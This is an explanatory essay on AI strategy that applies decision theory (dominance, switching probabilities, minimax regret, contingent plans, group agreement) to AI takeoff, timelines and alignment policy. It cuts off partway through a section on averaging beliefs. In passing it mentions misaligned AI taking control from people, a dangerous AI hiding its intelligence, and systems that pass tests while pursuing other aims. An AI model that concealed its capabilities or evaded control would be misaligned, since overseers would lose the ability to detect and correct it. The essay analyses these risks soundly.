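# Separating What to Do in Each AI Scenario from How Likely Each Scenario Is

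## What it means to separate action from probability in AI strategy

AI strategy is the study of what governments, companies, funders and researchers should do about the prospect of AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people now do. People who study it disagree about when such AI will arrive, how fast it will improve after that, and how likely it is to end in disaster. The usual way to choose a policy under uncertainty is to estimate the probabilities first and then pick the policy that does best on average. But in AI strategy the estimates have stayed far apart for years, so some writers have suggested describing the main ways the future could go, working out what people should do in each, and acting on the points of agreement while the argument over probabilities continues separately.

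### The takeoff dispute

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. LessWrong's *AI Takeoff*, a reference entry on the forum that hosted much of the debate, calls a takeoff soft if the AI improves itself over years or decades, and hard if it happens much faster. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson defended the gradual view against Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who expected takeoff to last between a few hours and a few years. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano later defended the gradual view in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He and Yudkowsky debated the question in late 2021, in several posts and hours of chat-room discussion, which Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) summarizes.

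Christiano argues that a slightly worse version of an invention is usually easier to make than the invention itself. A slightly worse version of a world-changing machine would still change the world, so somebody would probably build it first and everybody would probably notice. From this he made a testable forecast that world output will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At the time, it was doubling about every twenty-five years. Alexander reports that Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

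Yudkowsky answered that progress can be abrupt in everything people care about even if it is smooth on some measure nobody is tracking. A nuclear pile just short of a chain reaction has nearly the same design as one just past it, but a very different output. The steps from rhesus monkey to chimpanzee and from chimpanzee to human each roughly quadrupled the number of neurons, but only the second produced mathematics and bombs. He also doubted that world output would give the warning Christiano expected, since regulators can delay self-driving cars for years and an AI smart enough to be dangerous might hide its intelligence. Christiano replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for building technology, whereas AI companies work directly on usefulness and so leave fewer large gains unexploited. He also expected AIs that are mediocre at improving AI to come before great ones. Yudkowsky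 replied that the gap between them might be a month or an hour.

Both men cared about this because the two views seemed to call for different work. If takeoff is slow, people will see the danger coming. They can test AI systems somewhat below human level, learn from the results and involve governments. But many companies and states will be acting at once, and none of them will control the outcome alone. If takeoff is fast, there is little warning and no room for trial and error, so researchers must have a theory of how to control such a system ready beforehand. Whoever builds the system first then controls the outcome. Alexander concluded that the slower the takeoff people expect, the less effort they should put into getting every technical detail right in advance, and the more into building the capacity to steer governments and companies.

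The exchange did not settle the probabilities because Christiano expected steady growth, while Yudkowsky expected steady growth and then sudden death. As Alexander put it, "these worlds look the same until you are dead." The two spent most of the chat trying to identify where they disagreed. Their audience shifted a little towards Yudkowsky. The probability of Christiano's four-year doubling fell by about 4 percent, to 69 percent, on the forecasting site Metaculus, and the median in a small reader survey moved from 5 to 7 on a scale where 9 meant strong agreement with Yudkowsky.

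Three months later they found one question on which their numbers differed, whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano put the probability below 8 percent and Yudkowsky above 16. In the summer of 2025, experimental models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold, so Yudkowsky's forecast was the better one. Taken at face value, a result that Yudkowsky thought twice as likely as Christiano did should move an onlooker from even odds between them to two to one in Yudkowsky's favor. But Christiano had written beforehand that it would be reasonable to hardly update at all, since neither of them had thought carefully about the question. *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, argues that the medals showed little even about mathematics, because the five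 solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already do and the sixth was much harder than anything a system had solved. Nearly four years of waiting had thus produced one weak piece of evidence, on a question some distance from the one at issue, and anyone waiting for the probabilities to converge before choosing between technical and political work would still not have chosen.

### What the disagreements are about

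Takeoff speed is one of three quantities that recur in these arguments, and people measure it in more than one way. Christiano used the growth of world output. Tom Davidson, in a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, counted the time from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. The two measures can differ because an AI might be able to do a job years before regulators let anyone use it. Progress would then show up in Davidson's measure before it showed up in output.

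Timelines are estimates of when AI will be able to do nearly all the cognitive work people do. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a note from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, uses a similar milestone: when AI carries out all the research that improves AI. It considers three dates for this milestone, the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045.

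Alignment difficulty is how hard it is to make advanced AI reliably pursue the aims its developers intend. Ordinary engineering and testing may be enough if the difficulty is low, but if it is high, a system can pass its tests and still pursue other aims once it is powerful enough to do so without being stopped.

These quantities are correlated. Forethought argues that long timelines and slow takeoff tend to go together, because if each improvement in AI is harder to get, the milestone comes later and progress after it is slower. Timelines may also affect how hard alignment is. If the milestone comes early, the decisive systems are more likely to resemble today's, which learn first from human writing and pick up a good deal about human values from it, unlike a system trained from scratch to win strategy games. Because these quantities are linked, people usually argue about scenarios rather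 than single quantities. A scenario is a description of one way the future could go, which planners use to test choices rather than to forecast.

Scenarios also differ in which threat they emphasize. In the Yudkowsky–Christiano debate, the threat is misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue their own aims and take control from people. Misuse means that people do harm with AI's help, for example by designing a pandemic virus. War between states could break out in the run-up to very powerful AI, when each side fears that the other will soon have a decisive advantage. Concentration of power means that a handful of people, perhaps one company's leaders or one government, use AI to gain control over everyone else. People who agree on the scenario can still favor opposite policies because they worry about different threats. For example, Alexander sees an advantage in a fast takeoff because a single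 actor would have complete control and could do everything right without lobbying anyone. Someone who worries mainly about concentration of power would see that control as the catastrophe.

### The proposal and its three forms

Alexander ended his account of the debate with an early version of the proposal. He wrote that everyone is uncertain enough to justify preparing for both kinds of takeoff. Because the field lacked ideas more than other resources, he thought people should carry out any good idea for either kind, and consider which is more likely only in the few cases that involve a real trade-off. Forethought defines the separation more exactly in its note. The value of a piece of work depends on the probability of each scenario and on the work's leverage, meaning how much good it does if that scenario occurs. Forethought estimates only the leverage, but acknowledges that anyone making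 a decision must also consider the probabilities.

A scenario-conditional policy is what people should do if a given scenario is the true one. Examples are "if takeoff is fast, have the alignment theory finished beforehand" and "if takeoff is slow, build up the capacity of governments." A list of such policies doesn't settle what to do, because nobody knows which scenario is true. There are three ways to turn the list into a decision, and they differ considerably in the agreement they require.

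The simplest approach is to look for a robust action, one that does acceptably well in every scenario considered. For example, someone might start alignment research now on the assumption that AI will be doing all AI research by the end of 2027. Forethought points out that such work also builds up a community of researchers, who can turn to other problems if the date proves to be later. A person who expects 2045 can therefore support the work without giving up that view. A robust action may still fall short of the best one in some scenarios. In the 2045 scenario, recruiting students might have done more good for the same money. The gap between what an action achieves in a scenario and what the best available action would have achieved there is called its regret. An action is robust if its regret is tolerable in every scenario, though people can disagree about what is tolerable. This is the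 approach that planners in other fields have developed furthest, in a method called robust decision making. The AI 2027 forecasters and their critics from AI as Normal Technology also tried it in a joint essay.

A contingent plan sets out different actions for different scenarios and ties each action to a trigger, an observable event or measurement that shows when to take it. Suppose a funder holds back half its money, and two of its trustees disagree completely about AI timelines. They can still agree in advance on how to spend it. If an AI company shows that its systems now do its research unaided, the money goes at once to safety techniques that are ready to use. If that has not happened by the end of 2027, the money goes to things that pay off slowly, such as student outreach or support for junior politicians who may later hold higher office.

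A contingent plan fails if its trigger comes too late or not at all. Each measure takes time to put in place, and one that needs two years of preparation is no help if takeoff is over six months after the trigger. Christiano's own yardstick, world output doubling in four years, would make a poor trigger because a government waiting for it would get a signal if he is right but never if Yudkowsky is. The plan needs an early observation on which their views clearly differ, which the two could not find in 2021.

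Where neither a robust action nor a workable trigger exists, one can still calculate how much the disagreement matters by finding the switching probability, which is the probability of a scenario at which the better of two actions changes. Forethought estimates that a future without an AI takeover is worth 30 to 50 percent more if the milestone comes in 2035 than if it comes in 2027, mainly because the earlier date carries a greater risk of extreme concentration of power. It calls its note rough and has limited confidence in the conclusions. Suppose a researcher can choose between two projects. One would cut the risk of takeover by 3 percentage points if the milestone comes in 2027, and the other would cut it by 1 point if the milestone comes in 2035. Each would do nothing in the other scenario. If those are the only two scenarios and *p* is the probability of 2027, then using the 50 percent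 figure, the first project is worth 3*p* and the second 1.5(1 − *p*). These are equal when *p* is one third, so that is the switching probability.

A disagreement about probabilities matters for this researcher's decision when the switching probability, the point at which the best advice changes, falls between the two estimates. Colleagues who put 2027 at 40 and 90 percent should give the researcher the same advice, while colleagues who put it at 25 and 40 percent should give opposite advice. The size of a disagreement is therefore a poor guide to its importance. For the second pair, the timing of AI is a crux, a question whose answer would change someone's view on the larger dispute, so they have good reason to keep arguing about it. This form of the proposal still uses probabilities, but it helps identify which arguments about them are worth having.

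### Two assumptions

All of this assumes that people agree on what to do once they accept a scenario for the sake of argument. The 2021 debate gives some reason to doubt that. Yudkowsky briefly supposed, much as Christiano expected, that AI would advance in many small steps along a well-funded and well-known path, and said he thought everyone would still die. Assuming a takeoff speed did not settle how hard alignment would be, and most of the policy depends on that. A reader quoted by Alexander thought the slow scenario might be more frightening than the fast one, because the situation would keep changing while people tried to carry out a careful plan.

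Adding details to a scenario, such as slow takeoff, hard alignment, two rival states and a weak regulator, should make it easier to agree on what to do in it. But each added detail multiplies the number of scenarios and makes it harder to tell which one is true. If a scenario specified which policies work, people would agree only because there was nothing left to disagree about. Factual detail also can't settle differences in values. Forethought rates the 2045 future lower than the 2035 one mainly because China and other authoritarian governments would have more influence over it, and someone could accept every fact in the scenario but weigh that influence differently.

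The proposal also assumes that agreeing on what to do in each scenario settles what to do today. But people must act before they know which scenario they are in, and with limited resources. If everyone agrees that technical work is best under fast takeoff and political work under slow takeoff, a young researcher who can pursue only one career still doesn't know which to choose. Alexander's version avoided this problem by assuming that ideas were scarcer than resources, so there would be few real trade-offs. Forethought, writing four years later, expects a shortage of skilled people on a 2027 timeline, which would force a choice. Waiting does not always avoid the choice either, because some work meant for long timelines loses value if delayed, according to the note. Planners call this situation deep uncertainty, in which people must act even though they do not know, or cannot agree on, the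 probabilities or the right model.

The two assumptions can fail separately. Strategists might agree on what to do in every scenario and still not agree on a decision, or they might settle on one action for reasons unrelated to agreement about scenarios. Evidence that experts agree once they take a scenario as given therefore supports only one of the assumptions. The proposal also needs evidence that people can use this agreement to decide what to do while they still dispute the probabilities.

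## Decision theory: when a choice does not depend on probabilities

Decision theory is the study of how to choose between actions whose results are uncertain. The standard rule is to maximize expected value. For each action, a person multiplies the value of its result in each scenario by the probability of that scenario and adds up the products, then chooses the action with the highest total. People who assign different probabilities will often choose different actions, but decision theorists have worked out fairly exactly when they will choose the same one.

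### The sure-thing principle

The statistician Leonard Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, introduced the best-known exception with a story about a businessman. The man is thinking of buying a property whose value may depend on the next presidential election. He decides that he would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and that he would also buy if he knew the Democrat would win. Savage concluded that he should buy, even though he does not know who will win. Savage called the general rule the sure-thing principle: if someone would prefer one action to another knowing that an event occurs, and would also prefer it knowing that the event does not occur, she should prefer it without knowing either way.

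Suppose buying is better than not buying by an amount *a* if the Republican wins and by *b* if the Democrat wins, and let *r* be the probability that the Republican wins. The expected advantage of buying is *ra* + (1 − *r*)*b*. When *a* and *b* are both positive, so is the sum, whatever *r* is. Savage was writing about one person, but the argument extends to several. Two business partners can agree to buy however much they disagree about *r*, because neither needs it to see that buying is better. They don't have to agree on *a* and *b* either, as long as each thinks that both amounts are positive. Decision theorists say that one action dominates another when it does at least as well in every scenario and better in at least one.

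*The Sure-Thing Principle* (Baccelli and Hartmann, 2023) distinguishes two meanings of "knowing" who wins in Savage's story. The knowledge may settle everything that matters, so that buying has one definite result, or it may only narrow the possibilities, so that the businessman still has to weigh those that remain. An AI scenario nearly always leaves some possibilities open. Someone who supposes that alignment is hard still does not know whether rival states would join in a halt, and the case for halting depends partly on that. Two people could therefore accept the same scenario and still rank the actions differently, because they put different probabilities on what the rivals would do.

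Savage remarked that people can all too seldom decide the way the businessman does. In a hard choice, each action is usually the better choice in some scenario. For example, a government might have to choose between letting AI companies proceed and making them halt now. The numbers in this example are illustrative, on a scale where 100 is the best result.

| Action | Alignment is easy | Alignment is hard |
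|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 100 | 20 |
| Halt now | 70 | 60 |

Halting forgoes 30 points of benefit if alignment turns out to be easy and prevents 40 points of harm if it turns out to be hard, so neither action dominates the other. Dominance can still rule out other options. If somebody proposed halting and also dismissing the safety researchers, the result would be 65 points if alignment is easy and 50 if it is hard. Everyone could reject this proposal without discussing probabilities, because an ordinary halt is better in both cases, but they would still have to choose between the original two actions.

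Let *p* be the probability that alignment is hard. Proceeding has an expected value of 100 − 80*p*, and halting has one of 70 − 10*p*. These are equal when *p* is 3/7, or about 43 percent, which is the switching probability. If two officials put *p* at 10 and 80 percent, proceeding has the higher expected value for the first and halting for the second.

### Choosing after seeing the scenario

Now suppose that the government will find out whether alignment is easy or hard before it has to choose. It can then adopt a contingent plan, and with two actions and two scenarios there are four to choose from:

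| Plan | Alignment is easy | Alignment is hard |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed in both scenarios | 100 | 20 |
| Halt in both scenarios | 70 | 60 |
| Proceed if easy, halt if hard | 100 | 60 |
| Halt if easy, proceed if hard | 70 | 20 |

The plan to proceed if alignment is easy and halt if it is hard dominates the other three plans, although no single action was dominant. The choice of plan therefore does not depend on *p*. An official who thinks hard alignment is almost certain should choose the same plan as one who thinks it is almost impossible.

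Savage showed why this holds in general. What a person does if an event occurs does not affect the results if it does not occur, so she can plan for each case separately. For each case, she should choose the action she prefers on the assumption that the case is the actual one, and she does not need the event's probability to do so. If governments could always wait to learn which scenario they were in before acting, they would need only a list that assigns a policy to each scenario, such as the strategy map by the research group Convergence Analysis.

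Decision makers usually have to give something up to find out which scenario they are in. Savage gives the example of a cook who has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth egg that may be rotten. Breaking it into the bowl could ruin the other five, and throwing it away could waste a good egg. Breaking it into a saucer first avoids both mistakes, but the cook then has to wash the saucer. The government's equivalent is to build the capacity to halt: tests that would reveal that alignment is hard, inspectors to run them, and the legal power to stop companies from training new models. Suppose this lowers the government's score by 3 points, and the government then chooses after seeing the scenario. It gets 97 points if alignment is easy and 57 if it is hard.

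This third action does not dominate the others, because proceeding is still 3 points better if alignment is easy and halting now is 3 points better if it is hard. Probabilities therefore matter again, but much less than before. Building the capacity has an expected value of 97 − 40*p*, which makes it the best option when *p* is between 7.5 and 90 percent. The officials at 10 and 80 percent, who would have opposed each other over a halt, can now agree to build the capacity. People outside that range, even those certain that alignment is easy or hard, would consider it at most 3 points worse than their preferred option.

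These results depend on how many points building the capacity subtracts. If it subtracted 10 points, building it would be best only at probabilities between 25 and 67 percent, and if it subtracted more than about 17, building it would never be best.

Such a plan can work even if the evidence does not bring people's opinions together. In another of Savage's examples, Peter and Paul must bet jointly on which side won the majority in a large vote. Peter is practically certain that 55 percent voted in favor, and Paul that 55 percent voted against. Before seeing a random sample of 1,001 ballots, they agree to bet on whichever side leads in it. Each thinks the sample has only about a 0.0008 chance of favoring the wrong side, so each is happy with the arrangement.

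However, seeing the ballots may not persuade the loser. Savage supposes that each man initially saw a one-in-ten-billion chance that he was wrong. Whichever man is wrong then has only about an even chance of ending up giving the truth a probability of at least 5 percent. He will probably blame the sample on bad luck and wish he could break the contract. A company that has promised to halt after a certain test result could easily end up in the same position.

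Savage used the proverb "Look before you leap" to describe settling a whole plan in advance, and he admitted that nobody can follow it completely. It would mean deciding now what to do in every situation that might arise, which is impractical even for a game of chess. People have to work with simplified problems, which he called small worlds, and he could give no general rule for selecting them. A table with two scenarios is a very small world, and its dominant plan may stop being dominant when someone adds a third, such as one in which alignment is hard and the tests fail to reveal it.

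### Minimax regret

There is also a way to choose without probabilities when nobody can observe anything first. It uses regret, which Savage called loss. Under the minimax regret rule, a person works out the greatest regret that each action could have, and takes the action for which this figure is smallest. In the government's case, the best available results are 100 if alignment is easy and 60 if it is hard, which gives these regrets:

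| Action | Alignment is easy | Alignment is hard | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Halt now | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Build the capacity, then choose | 3 | 3 | 3 |

If only the first two actions are available, a government that follows the rule will halt, whatever anyone believes about alignment. Ignoring those beliefs is a doubtful advantage, because an official who thinks there is a 1 percent chance that alignment is hard would have to support the halt, even though by her own estimate proceeding is worth 99.2 points and halting is worth 69.9.

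Savage thought the rule could not be defended unconditionally. His counterexample, first published in 1954, was an even-money bet that internal combustion engines in American cars would be obsolete by 1970. Betting against obsolescence was plainly a sound investment, but anyone following the rule would toss a coin to decide whether to accept, because Savage allowed people to choose at random between actions. If the government also chose at random, proceeding with a probability of 3/7 and halting with a probability of 4/7, it would cut its greatest expected regret from 30 to about 17, though it is hard to imagine a government defending a choice made by lot.

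Savage was more willing to accept the rule where the greatest regret is small. He imagined a critic who recommends some other action on the strength of long experience or a tip from his broker. Savage would reply that he respects the critic's information, but that anyone can check how little his own choice could lose, which the critic cannot say of the alternative. The government could give the same reply if it chose the third action on the list, which risks a regret of 3, against 30 or 40 for the other actions. Savage thought that such cases arise mainly because people can make observations, and the cost of an observation usually does not depend on how much is at stake. So the rule is most persuasive when a contingent plan keeps the greatest regret small, and in the government's case almost everyone would choose that plan on expected value anyway.

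Minimizing the greatest regret is different from avoiding the worst result. The worst result of halting is 60 points, and the worst result of building the capacity is 57. A government that looked only at worst results would therefore halt and refuse to pay for tests, however cheap. Savage found this rule absurd. He compared it to throwing away a ladder you suspect is defective, no matter how many tests suggest that it is sound.

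The regret rule also has a weakness, which is that its ranking of two actions can depend on what else is on the list. Suppose the third action is replaced by a government subsidy for a race to build AI faster, which scores 115 points if alignment is easy and none if it is hard. The best available result in the easy scenario is now 115. The greatest regret of halting rises to 45, while that of proceeding stays at 40, so the rule now favors proceeding. The race comes last, with a greatest regret of 60. The order of proceeding and halting has changed although nobody has learned anything new about either, so a lobbyist could change it just by getting an extreme proposal onto the list. Planners of water supplies and coasts often use a looser test called robust satisficing, in which they look for results that are good enough in as many scenarios as possible.

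### Acting before the evidence arrives

Even the third action required the government to give up 3 points before it knew the scenario, because passing laws and training inspectors takes time. A warning comes too late if it leaves less time than these preparations take. It also comes too late if it follows an irreversible step. Once a company has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, nobody can recall all the copies, and a halt ordered afterward achieves less.

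Suppose that when alignment is hard, the warning comes in time only half the time. Otherwise the government sees nothing wrong and proceeds. In the hard scenario it then gets 60 points half the time and 20 the other half, minus the 3 it paid, for an average of 37. The expected value of the plan falls to 97 − 60*p*, and the plan is best only when *p* lies between 15 and 54 percent. The officials at 10 and 80 percent are back in disagreement, one wanting to proceed and the other to halt. The range shrinks further as timely warnings become less likely:

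| Chance of a timely warning if alignment is hard | Probability of hard alignment at which the plan is best |
|---|---|
| 100% | 7.5% to 90% |
| 75% | 10% to 67.5% |
| 50% | 15% to 54% |
| 25% | 30% to 45% |
| Below 17.5% | None |

Late warnings mostly reduce support for the plan among pessimists, who would rather halt immediately than rely on a warning. False alarms reduce support more among optimists. If warnings always come in time but half of the easy cases also trigger a false alarm, the range is about 33 to 80 percent.

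When half of the warnings come late, hearing no warning is some evidence that alignment is easy, but not proof. Someone who initially put the probability that alignment is hard above 60 percent should still want to halt after hearing nothing, while someone who put it below 60 percent should want to proceed. So when the observation is imperfect, even the plan's instructions can depend on people's initial probabilities.

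The chance of a timely warning is also a probability, and strategists disagree about it because it depends on takeoff speed. Two officials could both put hard alignment at 60 percent and still favor different policies. If one expects a slow takeoff and a 90 percent chance of a timely warning, she should support building the capacity. If her colleague expects a fast takeoff and puts that chance at 20 percent, he should want to halt now. Their disagreement may be easier to deal with than one about how hard alignment is, because a legislature can't change that difficulty but can shorten the preparation time by passing the necessary law early.

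Uncertainty about timing also affects which work to start first. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argues that, other things being equal, people should prefer to do work earlier and to work on risks that might come early. His reasons are that nobody knows when each risk will arrive, that extra work brings diminishing returns, and that more people will probably work on these risks later. Someone with long timelines can accept this argument without shortening them, since later workers can still address the dangers that come late. But the "other things" include how likely the danger is to come early, and if she thinks that chance is only one in a thousand, she may reasonably decide not to work on it.

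### Splitting a fixed budget

A government either halts or does not, so its best choice changes only when *p* crosses a switching probability. A funder who can divide her money has no such threshold, so any change in the probabilities may change the best way to divide it.

How much it changes depends on how quickly the benefit of extra spending falls off. *Estimating the cost effectiveness of research*, an overview of methods for judging research funding, treats logarithmic returns, where each doubling of the money brings the same additional benefit, as a reasonable first approximation for a whole field. Suppose that some research helps only if alignment is hard, other research helps only if it is easy, and the stakes are equal in both scenarios. If the funder spends a share *x* of her budget on the hard scenario, her expected benefit is *p* log *x* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *x*), apart from a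 constant. Extra money adds benefit at the rate *p*/*x* in the hard scenario and (1 − *p*)/(1 − *x*) in the easy one. She should move money towards the scenario with the higher rate until the two rates are equal, which happens when *x* = *p*, so that each scenario's share of the budget equals its probability. If the stakes differ, the shares should be proportional to probability multiplied by stakes.

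If one trustee puts the probability of hard alignment at 20 percent and another at 80 percent, each will want to give it that share of the money. No division is best by both their estimates, but they still have good reason to compromise. Under the same formula, each trustee should consider an equal division about as good as her own favorite division of a budget 18 percent smaller. Accepting the other trustee's division would be like losing 56 percent of the budget.

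The formula depends on the assumption that returns are logarithmic. The Global Priorities Project, a group that studied how to set priorities between problems, describes a task with a repetitive, predictable part of difficulty 1,000 and another part of unknown difficulty. Nobody can complete the task with less than 1,000 units of work, so its returns are not even approximately logarithmic. If research for the hard scenario is like this, a small proportional share could be wasted, and the funder should either pay for all of the predictable part or spend her money elsewhere.

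A funder must also count what other people will spend, now and in the future. In an essay on takeoff speeds, Cotton-Barratt and Ord, two researchers on existential risk, argue that a slow takeoff would alarm the public and might lead to hundreds of times as much safety work as before. A fast takeoff would leave no time for this. They conclude that safety research today should generally focus on fast takeoff, because extra work would matter much more there.

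If returns to safety work are logarithmic, and there will end up being 100 times as much of it in a slow takeoff as in a fast one, then a little extra work now does 100 times as much good in the fast one. When the stakes are equal, the fast scenario is the better target as long as its probability is more than 1 in 101, or about 1 percent. Christiano, who gave it about one chance in three, could accept this as readily as Yudkowsky. A very wide range of probabilities therefore leads to the same answer to this budget question, though the answer depends on a guess about how societies would react and on the assumption that researchers can do useful work before they know what the dangerous systems will look like.

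### When an action changes the odds

Every calculation so far has assumed that each scenario's probability is the same whichever action is taken. The sure-thing principle also assumes this, and the philosopher Richard Jeffrey showed what happens without it. *The Sure-Thing Principle* (Pearl, 2016) retells his example. Suppose the businessman's election is for mayor, and he has good reason to think that buying the property would improve the chances of the Democrat, whom he expects to be a disaster for the city. Once the election is over, he would be glad to buy, whoever had won. Yet he might be right not to buy beforehand. The earlier sum fails because *r* now depends on whether he buys.

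In other cases the mistake is obvious, as with the student in Titelbaum's textbook chapter *Decision Theory* who decides not to study because the effort is wasted if he is going to pass and also if he is going to fail. Titelbaum also describes an example of Jeffrey's about nuclear weapons, in which a nation knows that its rival will follow its lead. War is worth −100 if both have armed and −50 if both have disarmed. Peace is worth 0 if they have armed and 50 if they have disarmed. Disarming is therefore better by 50 points whether there is war or peace. But a believer in deterrence might put the probability of war at 10 percent if the nation arms and 80 percent if it disarms. On those figures, arming has an expected value of −10 and disarming −30, so arming is the better choice even though disarming dominates. Opponents of deterrence would reject those probabilities, but dominance cannot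 settle that disagreement.

Jeffrey proposed using the principle only where the scenarios are independent of the actions. Pearl considers this stricter than necessary, because an action can be correlated with a scenario without causing it, and only causal influence undermines the principle. Titelbaum gives the example of a drinker who hesitates over a third cocktail because people who order one tend to have addictive personalities, and such people tend to become smokers. Ordering the drink would be a bad sign, but it would not change his personality, so he might as well order it. Similarly, the governments that build a capacity to halt may tend to be those that already have reason to expect trouble, but that correlation would not be an argument against building it.

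One possible repair is to describe the scenarios differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) discusses a smoker deciding whether to quit. She should not use a long life and a short life as her scenarios, because smoking affects which she gets. She could instead use how her body tends to react to smoking, which her decision does not alter. The student's new scenarios would include one in which he will pass only if he studies. Studying is clearly better in that scenario, so his argument fails. AI strategists could likewise replace "takeoff is fast" with a scenario describing how fast takeoff would be under each policy. But as the entry points out, people can set up the problem this way only if they already know which facts are independent of their actions. They also lose much of the simplicity that made reasoning scenario by scenario attractive.

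Cotton-Barratt and Ord describe a case of this kind in AI. Some researchers have hoped to build neuromorphic AI, which is modeled on the brain. Such a system would probably be much harder to understand and control than one with a clearer internal structure. That would make it a bad design to have in a fast takeoff, and people concerned about safety had argued against it for that reason. But a system that is hard to understand may also be less able to redesign itself quickly, so choosing this design could make a fast takeoff less likely. Because Cotton-Barratt and Ord think a slow takeoff would be much better, they suggest that people should perhaps prefer the neuromorphic approach.

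Suppose, for illustration, that a clear design is worth 90 points in a slow takeoff and 40 in a fast one, and that a neuromorphic design is worth 80 and 20. The clear design is better in both scenarios. If it leads to a fast takeoff 60 percent of the time, its expected value is 60. If the neuromorphic design leads to a fast takeoff only 10 percent of the time, its expected value is 74. The neuromorphic design would be the better choice as long as it brought the chance of a fast takeoff below one in three. Asking only which design is better in each scenario would miss this effect. Cotton-Barratt and Ord offer no evidence that the effect is anywhere near this large, and they say only "perhaps".

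They therefore conclude that a researcher doing technical safety work may reasonably assume a fast takeoff, since early work matters most in that scenario. Someone choosing a strategic direction for the field should not, because the choice may affect how likely a fast takeoff is. They add that safety researchers who keep warning people about the power of self-improving AI might encourage somebody to build it.

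An action can even improve the average result in every scenario while making things worse overall. Pearl discusses a version of this known as the Will Rogers phenomenon, after a joke that migrants from Oklahoma raised the average intelligence of both Oklahoma and California when they moved. Suppose there are three equally likely futures, two with slow takeoff, worth 90 and 60 points, and one with fast takeoff, worth 30. A policy speeds up the future worth 60, turning it into a fast takeoff worth 50. The average for slow takeoff rises from 75 to 90 and the average for fast takeoff rises from 30 to 40, but the overall average falls from 60 to about 57. A strategist who compared the averages one scenario at a time would approve the policy, even though it makes one future worse and improves none.

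The government in the worked example should make the same check before it builds a capacity to halt. AI companies might take more risks if they expected inspectors to catch their mistakes, and riskier designs could make alignment harder. If the initial probability of hard alignment is 40 percent, proceeding is worth 68 points, halting now is worth 66, and building the capacity is worth 81, assuming a warning always comes in time. Building the capacity remains the best action unless it raises the probability of hard alignment above 72.5 percent. Officials who disagree about how companies would respond can still agree to build it, provided none of them expects the probability to rise that far.

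## Theories of group agreement: acting together while disagreeing about probabilities

The two officials in the government's example agreed to build a capacity to halt AI development, although one put the probability that alignment is hard at 10 percent and the other at 80. Economists and philosophers who study group decisions have asked how strongly such agreement supports a choice. They usually start from the Pareto principle, which holds that if everyone in a group prefers one option to another, the group should prefer it too. When people hold different beliefs, a group that follows this principle can choose an option that is certain to do harm.

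### Agreement for opposite reasons

*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) describes two gentlemen who have agreed to fight a duel, though either can still back out. Each man values winning at 1, calling off the duel at 0, and losing, which is fatal, at −5, so he should fight only if he puts his chance of winning above five in six, or about 83 percent. Each is at least 85 percent sure that he will win, so both want to fight, and by the Pareto principle the duel is better than calling it off. But their true chances of winning add up to 100 percent, so at least one of them is badly wrong. Together they are certain to lose 4 points, because one gains 1 and the other loses 5.

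The two men agree to duel only because they disagree about both who will win and who ought to win. Mongin (2015) named this "spurious unanimity" in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*. Gilboa and colleagues argued only that nobody can justify the duel by pointing out that both men want it, not that society should forbid it. Two governments that reject an AI treaty because each expects to win the race would be in much the same position.

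Mongin's own example is a bridge between a poor, traditional country and a rich, fast-growing neighbor. An international organization will pay for the bridge if the people of the poor country agree. Some of them want it because they expect foreign goods and habits to displace a way of life they think backward. The rest love that way of life and expect the bridge to bring only a little convenience, since their country is too small to interest foreign businessmen. Everybody therefore wants the bridge, but Mongin argues that the organization should not treat this agreement as a reason to build it. Anyone who decides on a group's behalf needs reasons, and a bare preference is not one, because people may prefer something without having considered its consequences. The organization must therefore look at the reasons behind the preferences, and these contradict each other. It could side with one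 camp, but then it would be relying on that camp's argument and the agreement would add nothing. The contradiction is not a reason to reject the bridge either.

Mongin shows that in Savage's framework any difference in probabilities is enough to produce such cases, provided the two people also rank some pair of outcomes in opposite ways. Suppose one strategist puts the probability of a fast takeoff at 60 percent and another puts it at 70. Both agree that a spinner lands on red 77 percent of the time. The first then thinks there is a 46 percent chance that takeoff is fast and the spinner lands on red, and the second thinks there is a 54 percent chance. If the first wants a private company to lead AI development and the second wants a state laboratory to, both will welcome a rule that gives the lead to the state laboratory if both things happen and to the company otherwise, because each thinks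 the rule is more likely than not to produce the outcome he wants.

Nobody would propose that rule, but ordinary procedures can work the same way. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) describes an amendment whose supporters and opponents both favor a two-thirds voting rule, because each camp believes more than two-thirds of voters are on its side.

A conditional AI policy could hide a similar conflict. Suppose a company and a regulator agree that the company may release a model if it passes a safety test and must shelve it if it fails. If both want safe models released and dangerous ones shelved, their different expectations about the result do no harm. But the company may want to release the model whatever the result, and sign only because it is 95 percent sure of a pass. The regulator may want the model shelved whatever the result, and sign because she is 95 percent sure of a failure.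 Their agreement is then a bet, and the loser will try to get out of it. Savage's Peter and Paul also expected opposite results from their sample of ballots, but they were betting jointly, so they would win or lose together.

### Why averaging does not solve the problem

A group could try to compromise by averaging its members' probabilities and, separately, their values, then choosing the option with the highest expected value. In the duel, if both men's values count equally, a victory for either is worth −2 to the group, the average of 1 and −5. The duel therefore has an expected value of −2 whatever probability the group settles on, so the group refuses it even though both members want it.

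Unequal weights raise the duel's score above zero only when one man has almost all the weight. If each man is 90 percent sure of winning and one gets 95 percent of the weight in both averages, the duel still scores slightly below zero.

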